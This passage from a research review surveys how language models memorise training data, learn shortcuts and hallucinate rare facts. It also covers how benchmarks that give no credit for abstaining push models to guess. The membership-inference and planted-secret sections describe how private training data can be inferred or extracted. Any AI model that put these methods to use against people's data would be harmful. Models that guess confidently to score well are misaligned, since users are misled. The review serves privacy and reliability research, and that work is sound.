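But Feldman's learner has to predict new data, and the theory doesn't penalise it for storage. In the Zipf example, if a model predicts ten times as much data as it trained on, a subpopulation that appeared once in training will appear almost five times on average. Storing its label could then save at least as many bits in predicting the new data as the label takes up. A prequential code also favours this kind of memorisation, because it never counts the stored bits separately.

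Memorisation limits how small a model can be, because a model with a description of k bits can't hold more than k bits of information about its training examples. On the tasks that Brown and colleagues studied, any model below a certain size must therefore fall short of the best accuracy. With enough data to identify which details can be dropped, a learner could solve some of these tasks with an exponentially smaller model.

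### Why both repeated and unusual texts are memorised

Some studies find that models mostly memorise text that occurs many times, and others find that they memorise unusual text. *Apertus* (2025) reports that a model from the open Apertus family closely reproduced only 22 of the 10,672 book passages tested. All 22 came from famous works that appear many times in its corpus, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. Morris and colleagues found instead that the texts with the most unintended memorisation had many rare words. Their dataset was mostly English, but 17 of the 20 most memorised texts contained passages in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew.

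The studies defined memorisation differently. Apertus's developers looked for near-verbatim reproduction, which repetition makes more likely. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates and measured the bits a model saved compared with a reference model. A reference model trained on the Bible could also predict its verses, so the bits it saved on them would count as general knowledge.

Under the formula for unintended memorisation, a model can't save more bits on a text than the text takes to encode under the reference. A predictable sentence might take 20 bits and a Japanese sentence in an English corpus several hundred, so a model can memorise far more of the unusual one. Repetition determines how much of that the model stores.

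Tan and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by planting secret eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in the data used to fine-tune a small language model with an adapter. Training went through the data three times. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. Two-digit codes needed less repetition, as the adapter stored 5.4 of their 6.6 bits when they appeared four times.

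Text that is both unusual and repeated therefore gives a model the most to memorise and the most chances to memorise it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) measures how much the beginning of a passage raises the probability of its ending. The highest-scoring passages include web addresses, non-English text, text on niche subjects, and companies' terms and conditions that appear word for word on many sites.

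Without a reference, common text can look more memorised only because it is easier to predict. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method with an adjustable pressure to memorise. At the lowest setting, the loss on the endings of passages was 32.4 for frequent sequences and 36.8 for rare ones. At a high setting, the loss on rare sequences fell to 29.7, the largest drop of any group, but frequent sequences still had a lower loss.

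The training process may explain why repeated texts often need so many copies before a model memorises them. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Hedderich (2026) followed duplicated and rare sequences through the training of the Pythia models. The models memorised a sequence of either kind when its updates pointed in consistent directions. But updates from other text made the models forget the duplicated sequences, so these needed more repetitions.

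Frequency only partly predicts what a model will reproduce. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that unmemorised sequences tended to have less frequent tokens, but models also memorised some low-frequency sequences and failed to memorise some high-frequency ones. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that sufficiently large models were less likely to reproduce structurally complex sequences at moderate levels of duplication, while small models showed the opposite trend.

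### The privacy of people with unusual data

In a membership-inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular text, such as a patient record, was in a model's training data. The usual method is to guess that texts with an unusually low loss were. Morris and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text and found that the attack's score follows an S-shaped curve. The score is close to 1 when the model's capacity is large compared with the dataset, and falls to 0.5, no better than chance, when the dataset far exceeds the capacity. The curve predicted the scores for GPT-2 models with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, mostly to within about 1.5 percentage points.

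This law suggests that the average text in a very large corpus is safe from the attack, but unusual texts may not be. If thousands of people have similar records, removing one record hardly changes the model. A record unlike any other affects predictions that no other record supports, so the model's loss on it can reveal that it was in the training data. Brown and colleagues point out that the examples an accurate learner has to memorise in their problems are also the most likely to be sensitive, because they are unique members of small groups and include peculiar details.

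Text that appears only once in the training data isn't guaranteed to stay private. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined 1,767 texts that Comma, an open language model, generated without a prompt and that copied at least 50 tokens from its training data. In 18% of these texts, the first 50 tokens of the copied passage occurred only once in the data, while in 40% they occurred at least 100 times.

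A model can also reveal something about a person without reproducing any text. In one of Morris and colleagues' experiments, membership inference scored 0.97 although the model reproduced none of its training texts verbatim. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the model stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once, which raised the number's typical probability from about 1 in 90 million to 1 in 4 million. This would be of little use to an attacker. After four appearances, the typical probability was about 1 in 180, so someone who could test guesses would have a good chance of finding the number.

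The risk is greatest when developers fine-tune a model on a small private dataset, because the capacity is then large compared with the data. Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about ten megabytes of incompressible information. People often share these adapters separately from the model, including ones they trained on customer conversations or clinical notes.

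The fine-tuning method makes a large difference to memorisation. The adapters stored the secrets when trained directly on the correct answers. They stored none when trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for its own correct answers, because the model almost never produced a secret by chance. The experiment used one small model and artificial tasks. GRPO could still strengthen private information that a model already produces often.

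Removing exact duplicates helps but can miss slightly different copies. Apertus's developers left some tokens out of the training loss to keep the model from memorising whole passages. They selected these tokens based on the surrounding text, so a shift of a single token between two copies was enough to change the selection. The model could then learn the tokens left out of one copy from the other.

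Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee because it limits the influence of every record, including the unusual ones. But if a rare group appears in only one record, this limit also prevents the model from learning much about the group. Feldman's theory therefore predicts that differential privacy will reduce accuracy most for people from rare groups, who also have the most to gain from its protection.

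## Which pattern is learned when several fit the data

Several patterns often fit the same training data. The background of a photograph may predict its label almost as well as the object in front of it, and a wrong rule that many writers follow may predict their answers as well as the right one. Experiments give only limited support to the view that training, as a form of compression, picks out the truth because a true account is often simpler than a false one. Networks tend to learn simple and frequent patterns first, and training usually does not penalize a consistent falsehood for being false. Correct answers have gained a modest advantage mainly when the model could not predict the competing errors.

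### Cheap shortcuts and costlier rules

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* explains it with a two-part code. For a small dataset, a simple, inaccurate rule gives the shorter code. A complex, accurate rule makes up for its longer description once

N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex),

where N is the number of training labels, L is a rule's description length and D is its redundancy per label.

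In one experiment, small networks were trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more. In one version of the task, the digit's shape always determined the label, while its colour matched the label 75% of the time. A network that uses only colour needs 0.81 bits to encode each label, and one that recognises every shape needs none. If the shape rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule (an invented figure), the bits it saves on labels make up the difference after about 2,500 images. With fewer images, the colour rule gives the shorter total code, even though it is wrong about a quarter of the digits.

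More data can also lead a network away from a good rule. In another version, the shape gave the right label only 85% of the time, and the meaning of the colours was reversed in half the images. A pattern of pixels along the edge showed which half an image belonged to, so a network could predict every label by memorising the 100 edge patterns and combining them with the colour. The networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the edge patterns when they had more. The rule based on edge patterns gave a shorter code but would be useless on images with new patterns.

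Across many versions of the task, the dataset size at which the theory predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with the size at which the networks switched. The theory predicts a sudden jump, however, and the networks switched gradually. The researchers also estimated each rule's description length with a prequential code, which measures how quickly the same kind of network learns the rule, so the theory is partly a claim that networks first use what they learn easily.

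Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found a similar trade-off in small transformers. In one of their tasks, a model saw balls drawn from one of D urns and had to predict the next ball. It could estimate the urn's contents from the draws so far, which works for any urn. Or it could memorise the D training urns and work out which one it was seeing, which gives better predictions on those urns but fails on new ones. Their formula for the log odds that a model memorises is

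γN^(1−α) ΔL − C,

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much memorising lowers the loss, C is a penalty for the extra complexity, and γ and α are constants.

The first term grows during training until it outweighs the penalty. As the formula predicts, models trained on a moderate number of urns started with the general method and later switched to memorising. After fitting three constants, Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the models' outputs with a rank correlation of 0.97. The fitted penalty was smaller for wider networks, so larger models were more likely to memorise.

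### Minority examples on which a shortcut fails

A shortcut that works for most examples fails on the rest. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, using two image datasets. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, few of the blond people are men. Sagawa and colleagues gave the small groups extra weight in the loss, then measured the error rate in the worst-performing group.

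Larger networks had lower average error but did worse on the group with the highest error rate. On CelebA, the smallest network got 25.6% of that group wrong, while networks large enough to fit every training example got more than 60% wrong. On Waterbirds, the best small network had an error rate of 26.6% on the worst group, compared with 42.4% for the best network that fit every training example.

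Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large networks tend to learn the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. Suppose that the background gives the right label for 950 of 1,000 photographs, while the bird's shape, which is harder to make out, gives it for 800. A network that relies on the background has to memorise 50 exceptions, and one that relies on shape has to memorise 200. The network would therefore tend to rely on the background, and it would fit every waterbird on land in the training set but get most new ones wrong. If the background were right for only half of the photographs, it would leave 500 exceptions, and relying on shape would require less memorisation. Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this argument for a simple linear model.

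The argument also explains why removing majority examples can help. Removing them until the groups were equal in size left only 3.4% of the CelebA data, yet it lowered a large network's worst-group error to 15.1%. With fewer majority examples, the shortcut no longer reduced memorisation by much. Giving minority examples more weight didn't help large networks, because a network that already fits every example can end up with the same solution whatever the weights.

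Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, calculated when a network learns the shortcut first. In an idealised model of a very wide network, this happens if

s(2α − 1) > c,

where s is the strength of the shortcut, c is the strength of the feature that really determines the label, and α is the share of examples on which the shortcut works. If α is 95%, the shortcut has to be only slightly stronger than the real feature. If α is 60%, it has to be five times as strong. Early in training, the loss on minority examples is then higher than it would be for random guesses.

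Language models learn shortcuts too. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia, using a different sentence structure for each subject area. The models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly in the subject's usual structure, but only 40% to 51% in another subject's structure. The largest model did no better than the smallest. Accuracy stayed at 90% or above when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites and kept the structure, so the models' answers depended little on what the sentences meant.

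The link between structure and subject was much stricter in this dataset than in ordinary text. Still, the accuracy of an OLMo 2 model without this training fell from 85% to 48% at classifying the sentiment of tweets when the prompt's structure came from another task. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy did not drop on the same test, but it was only 33% in both cases.

### Correct answers and scattered errors

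In these examples, the rule that people want the network to learn is the costlier one. The true rule could instead be the cheaper one if errors are scattered, because one correct rule predicts many answers while a model has to store unrelated mistakes one by one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, tested whether this gives correct answers an advantage. The latest version, renamed *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, adds stricter controls and withdraws three claims from the first:

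- that the preference for correct answers grows with the description length of the false system;
- that the correct answer falls below chance when it competes with a consistent false rule;
- that models of every size prefer correct answers to random errors.

Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems with worked solutions. In the main corpus, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Some corpora had random errors, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15.

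The first version compared the probability of the correct answer with that of one sampled error. This comparison is biased when errors take many forms. Suppose half of the answers are correct and the other half are spread evenly over ten errors. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error 5%. The correct answer will then have 91% of the combined probability in every pair, even though the model gives errors as a group the same probability as the correct answer.

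The latest version removes this bias by listing every error that the program generating the corpus could have made and adding up their probabilities:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(error)].

A model that reproduces the frequencies now scores 50%, however many forms the errors take. The choice of measure made a large difference for the models with 86 million parameters:

| Measure | Result for correct answers |
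|---|---|
| How often the correct answer beats one error | 87.4% |
| Share of probability compared with one error | 77.6% |
| Share of probability compared with all possible errors | 59.0% |

So the real advantage was about nine percentage points. A second corpus, in which each problem appeared only once, gave almost the same result, 59.4%.

On the main corpus, smaller models showed no advantage. The summed share was 18.6% with 3.5 million parameters, 31.6% with 12 million and 44.1% with 26 million. But these figures are probably too low, because a model that hasn't learned the mathematics also assigns probability to wrong answers. When Krestnikov trained models on correct solutions only, the largest scored 99.7% on a similar test and the smallest 64.1%, out of a possible 100%. The test on the main corpus could therefore have missed a small preference in the smaller models.

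Log loss doesn't reward even the advantage at 86 million parameters. Half of the answers were wrong, so an ideal compressor would give the correct ones a probability of exactly 50%. Giving them 59% takes about 0.02 more bits per answer. The extra nine points must come from how a limited network learns from contradictory data.

Scattered errors help the correct answer more when a model always writes its most likely continuation. With this method, the largest models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with one consistent false rule. This doesn't require a preference for correct answers, because a correct answer with half the probability is more likely than any single error when several errors share the other half.

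### Errors that follow one rule

A coherent error comes from a single consistent rule. One of Krestnikov's false rules multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so that 4(x + 2) becomes 4x + 2. The rule gives one wrong answer to each problem, which the model can predict as easily as the correct one.

The correct answers had no advantage over errors of this kind. Their share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. The false answers were slightly shorter on average, which made them easier to predict; the first version had instead interpreted such figures as a sign that correct answers did worse than chance. When both answers had the same length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%. It also stayed close to 50% for models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

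One false rule, based on a single stored constant, was an exception. It left the correct answer with 55.6% of the probability in the largest of the original models and 62.6% in the smallest. Krestnikov built this rule differently from the others and doesn't know which of its properties led to this result. Consistency is therefore not always enough for a false rule to compete equally with the correct one.

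When coherent errors were more common than correct answers, the models followed the majority. With the false rule in 60% of the data, a model with 3.5 million parameters preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% with the false rule in 70% of the data, and to 90% with it in 80%. Each problem had only one false answer, so scattered errors don't distort these results. But these percentages measure how often the model found the false answer more likely, not how much probability it gave that answer. A model that matched the 60% majority exactly would give the false answer a probability of 60%, and so would prefer it in every pair.

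### Two failed tests of a compression mechanism

If compression explains the preference for correct answers, the preference should grow as the false system takes more bits to describe. Krestnikov tested this prediction in two ways, and both results initially seemed to support it.

The first test assigned one of several false rules to each problem at random. In the smallest model, the correct answer scored higher in 46.6% of pairs when there was one false rule and 88.3% when there were ten. But more rules also meant more possible wrong answers, and when the correct answer was compared with all of them, its share fell from 47.9% to 38.7% instead of rising as predicted. The fall may mean little, because the measure underestimates the share for a model of this size.

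In the second test, a rule produced the errors using a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, with larger tables taking more bits to describe. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share compared with the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew. Compared with all possible errors, its shares for the four table sizes were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. The models had not fully learned the larger tables, so they spread probability over several wrong answers and gave less to the one Krestnikov had chosen for the comparison.

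Krestnikov also measured how well gzip compressed the correct and incorrect answers under nine conditions. The correct answer won more pairs when the errors were harder to compress, but four of the nine conditions used several false rules and so had the same bias. Krestnikov now treats compression as one possible interpretation of the results.

### When a model can predict the error

The next experiment kept the set of possible errors fixed and changed how easily a model could predict which one would appear. Krestnikov made most of the wrong answers by adding one of ten fixed numbers to a product. A selector, such as the last digit of a number in the problem, determined which of the ten to add. With a simple selector, a model could learn to predict the wrong answer. Harder selectors combined several digits, and no model learned the one that used all the numbers in the problem and drew on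 a larger set of errors.

The table gives the correct answer's share on problems the models had not seen in training. Krestnikov compared the correct answer with the same set of about 17 possible errors in every case except the single false rule.

| What determines the wrong answer | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| All the numbers in the problem | 54.8% | 54.6% |
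| Last digits of three numbers | 48.8% | not tested |
| Last digits of two numbers | 49.2% | not tested |
| Last digit of one number | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One false rule for every problem | 49.9% | 49.3% |

Correct answers had an advantage only when the model could not predict the error, and they did worst with the simplest selector. This suggests that predictability matters more than the length of the false system's description. It doesn't show that models prefer a false system they can learn, because at 474 million parameters the correct answer still got 65.1% of the probability split between it and the error the selector chose. Together, the two averages imply that about 43% of the total probability went to the correct answer, 23% to the selected error and 33% to other errors that the corpus would never have used for that problem. A model that had learned both systems perfectly would give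 the correct answer and the selected error 50% each. The correct answer's low share may therefore mean that the models were less sure of the mathematics.

Krestnikov can't separate these explanations, because the saved results contain only ratios of probabilities and the models no longer exist. The corpora with random errors and those with a simple selector also contained different problems, which may not have been equally easy to learn. A simple selector is easier to predict and also takes fewer bits to store, so the experiment doesn't rule out a role for compression. The architecture may matter too. All the models in the table used the Qwen3 architecture, and a GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters scored only 51.2% with random errors, too close to 50% to show an advantage.

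### A correct minority view

When the wrong answers in the majority differed from one another, models gave the correct minority more probability than its share of the training data. In one corpus, each problem appeared once with the correct answer and four times with random errors, so 20% of the solutions were correct. The models with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 36% of the probability, or 31% on problems where the answers were equally long. This is the best evidence in these experiments that training can favour a correct minority, though it comes from only two runs. When the wrong answers all contained the same mistake, as in the tests with 60% to 80% coherent errors, the models usually preferred the wrong answer.

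The first version made the stronger claim that a model still preferred correct answers when they made up only 10% of the corpus. That result came from comparing correct answers with a single error. A correct answer with a 10% share is more common than any one error if the other 90% is split evenly among more than nine errors, so the latest version no longer presents this result as evidence of a preference.

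Mathematics suits these experiments because each problem has a known answer and a program can list the possible errors. Nobody can list every false version of an ordinary paragraph, so the corrected measure can rarely be used on natural text. Krestnikov replaced names and other details in Wikipedia paragraphs using one fixed scheme, and the models preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs. This agrees with the results for coherent errors in mathematics, though the altered paragraphs differed in length from the originals.

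The mathematics corpora also leave out much of what could help a correct minority view in real text, where a false theory may conflict with measurements or with accepted facts in other fields. When Krestnikov added steps that checked a false rule's results against other calculations, the correct answer won 60.5% of pairs at 86 million parameters, compared with 51.4% without the checks. Krestnikov did not measure the correct answer's share against all possible errors, so the improvement may partly reflect a wider spread of wrong answers.

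When claims conflict, the style of the text they appear in also affects which one a model favours. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. Both versions of each biography appeared equally often but in different styles. The model gave the version written in newspaper style a higher probability than the version written in the style of a novel in 64% of comparisons, and favoured the correctly spelled version over the misspelled one in 60%.

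To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues attributed the conflicting claims to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people described, additional texts supported one group's version more often than the other's. The model then also favoured that group's claims about people whom no other text mentioned. When the groups had equal support, it favoured each about half the time. A correct minority claim could therefore benefit from appearing in a source that other texts usually confirm, even if they don't confirm that claim, but a false claim in the same source would benefit just as much.

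## Errors on rare facts and groups, and the effect of shrinking a model

A model can get rare facts wrong even if its corpus contains no errors. It may not have stored a fact that occurred only a few times, or it may have stored the fact but fail to recall it. The fact may also be missing from the corpus, in which case the model can only guess. These failures can't be told apart from the wrong answer alone, but they have different remedies.

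### Probabilities for rare sentences

Nobody can directly measure how much a model underestimates the probability of rare sentences in ordinary text, because the true probabilities are unknown. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by training a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million web sentences and treating its output as an artificial language, in which they could compute the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

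The new models gave most of the test sentences too little probability. This is unsurprising, because the average shortfall in bits over sentences drawn from the source is the redundancy, which is never negative. The shortfall was also larger for rarer sentences, which is more informative.

When LeBrun and colleagues garbled the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, the models gave the garbled versions too much probability. The probability missing from rare sentences therefore went mainly to strings that hardly belong to the language, and the models did not overestimate common sentences.

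After about five passes through the training sentences, a model assigned almost exactly the right probabilities to both rare and common ones, but the shortfall on new sentences remained. Training on up to 30 million fresh sentences reduced it at first, but then the improvement levelled off. The models were small by current standards, and LeBrun and colleagues note that text from GPT-2 probably has less structure than human language.

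### Accuracy on rare facts

Researchers usually measure how well a model has learned facts by whether it answers questions correctly. For each question, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. Models with up to 176 billion parameters were more accurate on questions with more such documents, and there was evidence that the relationship was causal. Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but they would have needed to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few relevant documents.

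Developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, so newer studies often use a topic's popularity as a substitute for its frequency in that data. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (*The Chronicles of RiDiC*, 2026) asked three language models to describe 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, grouped by Wikipedia page views. An automatic checker split each description into claims, usually 25 to 30, and searched Wikipedia for support for each one. The table gives the share of supported claims in GPT-5's English descriptions.

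| Subject | Popular | Middling | Rare | Gap between popular and rare | Gap when the checker had more pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% | 24 points | 13 points |
| Natural disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% | 25 points | 14 points |
| Car models | 77% | 72% | 63% | 14 points | 8 points |

Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did worse at every level of popularity. For Llama 3 8B, the share for rivers fell from 58% to 25%.

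The last column suggests that part of the gap comes from the checker. At first it used only the subject's own Wikipedia page, which is often short for a rare subject, so it could reject true claims. When it also used pages from a Wikipedia search, the gap shrank by almost half. But much of that reduction came from lower scores for popular subjects, so the extra pages may have introduced new errors.

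Braslavski and colleagues tested this more directly with river lengths, which they could compare with a database. GPT-5's typical error was 51 kilometres for popular rivers and 99 for rare ones, even though the rare rivers are generally shorter.

GPT-5 also scored lower in Chinese, with 38% to 42% of its claims supported overall, compared with 55% to 67% in English. The checker may again explain part of the difference. On test data translated into Chinese, it marked 53.9% of claims as supported, while human judges had accepted 61.7%.

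A model can also avoid errors on a rare subject by writing less about it. *Beyond Questions* (2026) therefore measured both precision, the share of a model's statements that were correct, and recall, the share of the known facts that it produced. From the least popular subjects to the most popular, GPT-5.4's precision rose only from 76% to 79%, while its recall rose from 24% to 39%. For DeepSeek V3.2, both rose by about ten percentage points. Llama 4 Scout produced less than a tenth of the known facts at every level of popularity.

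Models also often give incomplete answers when a question about a rare fact has several correct answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the three strongest models gave at least one correct answer in more than 97% of cases, but a complete answer in only about half. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave complete answers in 5.5% of cases on average.

Some rare knowledge is harder to reduce to single facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews work on languages, cultures, specialised fields and history. It cites a medical study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the patient's relevant characteristics.

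### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. To test storage, they gave a model the original text up to the answer and asked it to continue the text or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions about each fact without that text. Two of these reversed the fact, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

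GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts, which came from the least-viewed fifth of pages, and 99.5% of the popular ones, which came from the most-viewed fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Multiplying the stored and recalled shares shows that it could recall about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of all the popular ones. Only three or four points of that 24-point gap came from facts it had not stored.

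Letting the model reason before answering narrowed the gap in recall from about 21 points to 12.5. Across models designed to reason, reasoning first recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

Smaller models failed to store more of the facts, as one would expect if limited capacity leaves out rare ones. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of them with 1 billion parameters and 23% with 27 billion. In the largest models, capacity explains few of the errors on these facts. However, even little-viewed Wikipedia pages are more prominent than most of the web, so the results may not extend to rarer facts.

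The scoring also makes storage look easier than recall. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two storage tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four recall tests. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would appear to have stored 99% of the facts and recalled 66%. Requiring the model to pass all four recall tests also widens the gap between popular and rare facts. If the chance of passing each test were 95% for popular facts and 90% for rare ones, the difference in recall would be about 16 points.

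Search tools can help with both problems by putting the fact in the prompt, provided someone has published it. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieving relevant documents made accuracy depend less on how often a fact appeared in training. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Asai and colleagues found that retrieval helped most with less popular subjects, while large models without it remained competitive on popular ones.

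### Estimating what a corpus leaves out

Extra capacity doesn't help a model with an arbitrary fact that its corpus never mentions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses this to derive a minimum rate at which models trained to predict text will hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. The argument covers facts that follow no rule, such as birthdays, but not facts that a model can work out, such as which of two numbers is larger.

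The argument starts by estimating how much a corpus leaves out. Suppose a tiny corpus mentions birthdays ten times: Ana's four times, Ben's three times, and Chloe's, Dev's and Emil's once each. To estimate how likely the next mention is to be about someone new, we can remove one of the ten at random and treat it as the next mention. The person it mentions is missing from the other nine only if that person is Chloe, Dev or Emil, so the estimate is three in ten.

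This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953:

missing mass ≈ (number of facts that occur exactly once) / (total number of mentions).

The missing mass is the probability that the next fact mentioned does not appear in the corpus. A singleton is a fact that appears in the corpus exactly once.

A model that only repeated the five known birthdays would never write a false one, but it would give zero probability to about 30% of future mentions, so an arithmetic coder could not encode them. A model that reserved 1% of its probability for new people, instead of 30%, would use about 1.1 extra bits per mention. To keep its log loss low, the model has to reserve about 30% for unseen birthdays. It cannot predict which date is right for a new person, so it spreads that probability evenly over all 365. When it generates text, 364 out of 365 of these new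 birthdays are wrong, and about 29.9% of all the birthdays it writes are false.

The falsehoods therefore come from good compression. A lossless code needs codewords for everything that might be true, and sampling from the model turns those possibilities into statements, some of them false.

A model could memorise the singletons (the birthdays of Chloe, Dev and Emil) perfectly and still produce the same share of false birthdays, because the number of singletons only indicates how many people the corpus has left out.

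### Calibration and the lower bound

The argument assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. If a calibrated weather forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 30% of them. Kalai and Vempala extend this to generated text by grouping statements to which the model assigns equal probability. The model is calibrated if each group has the same total probability under the model as in real text.

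A calibrated model can still be wrong about nearly everything in a group. Suppose 30 people who are not in the corpus could come up. The model spreads its 30% probability over 30 × 365 = 10,950 possible birthday statements, but in real text the 30 true statements account for the whole 30%. The model is calibrated because the two totals match, even though only one in 365 of the possible statements is true.

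Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a version that covers answers to questions and allows the training data to include "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples N. W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ.

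δ measures the difference between two totals for the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/W: their total probability under the model and their total probability in the training distribution. If the totals differ, multiplying the model's probabilities for these answers by a suitable factor and renormalising would lower the log loss. Training to predict text therefore tends to make δ small. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, which fits this account.

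Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* with simple models that predict each item from the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 film facts, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose almost linearly from about 0 to 50%. It stayed below the share of singletons, as the bound allows, because miscalibration also increased.

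They also deliberately made models overconfident by repeating some training examples. Repeating as few as 5% of the examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, though the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight settings. The repetition moves probability from unseen statements to familiar ones, so the model makes fewer false statements but matches the source less closely.

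### New statements that may be true

The original proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that very few of them are true. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) show that under these assumptions the error rate depends mainly on the probability a model gives to statements absent from its corpus, which they call innovation, rather than on calibration. In the birthday example, a badly calibrated model that gave new people a total probability of 10% instead of 30% would still be wrong about 10% of the time. A model can avoid these errors only if it stops producing new statements.

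They also point out that the framework has no independent notion of truth. It defines a fact as any statement that the source of the corpus could produce. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that would never appear there counts as a hallucination.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, dispute the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In science, known results make some new ideas far more plausible than others. If each plausible idea has a probability between α and β of being true, then the expected ratio of correct to false ideas that a model produces from this group lies between

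α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β).

With α and β both at one half, the model produces one discovery for every falsehood. In experiments with models trained to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, a larger share of singletons in the training data consistently led to more correct proposals on results published after the models' knowledge ended. The same reserved probability that produces false birthdays can therefore produce true statements when the new facts follow partly from known ones.

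### Abstaining, and how tests reward guessing

The main objection to the claim that models must hallucinate is that a model can decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, arguing that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been trained only to predict text. A system that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would predict ordinary text poorly, but users don't need an assistant to do that well.

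Some models abstain reliably. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and told them they could answer "NA". The share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5 nano, a small model, had the lowest share, so abstaining doesn't depend on storing many facts. But a model that answered "NA" to every question would score perfectly, so the test doesn't show how well models separate what they know from what they don't.

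Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess so often because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing an unknown birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the model would get for saying "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests the researchers reviewed, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

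This effect was measured on 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA test. Four leading models answered each question twice, and a model abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table shows the results with and without this check. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from two published scores, one of which deducts a point for each error.

| Model | Correct without check | Wrong without check | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
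|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
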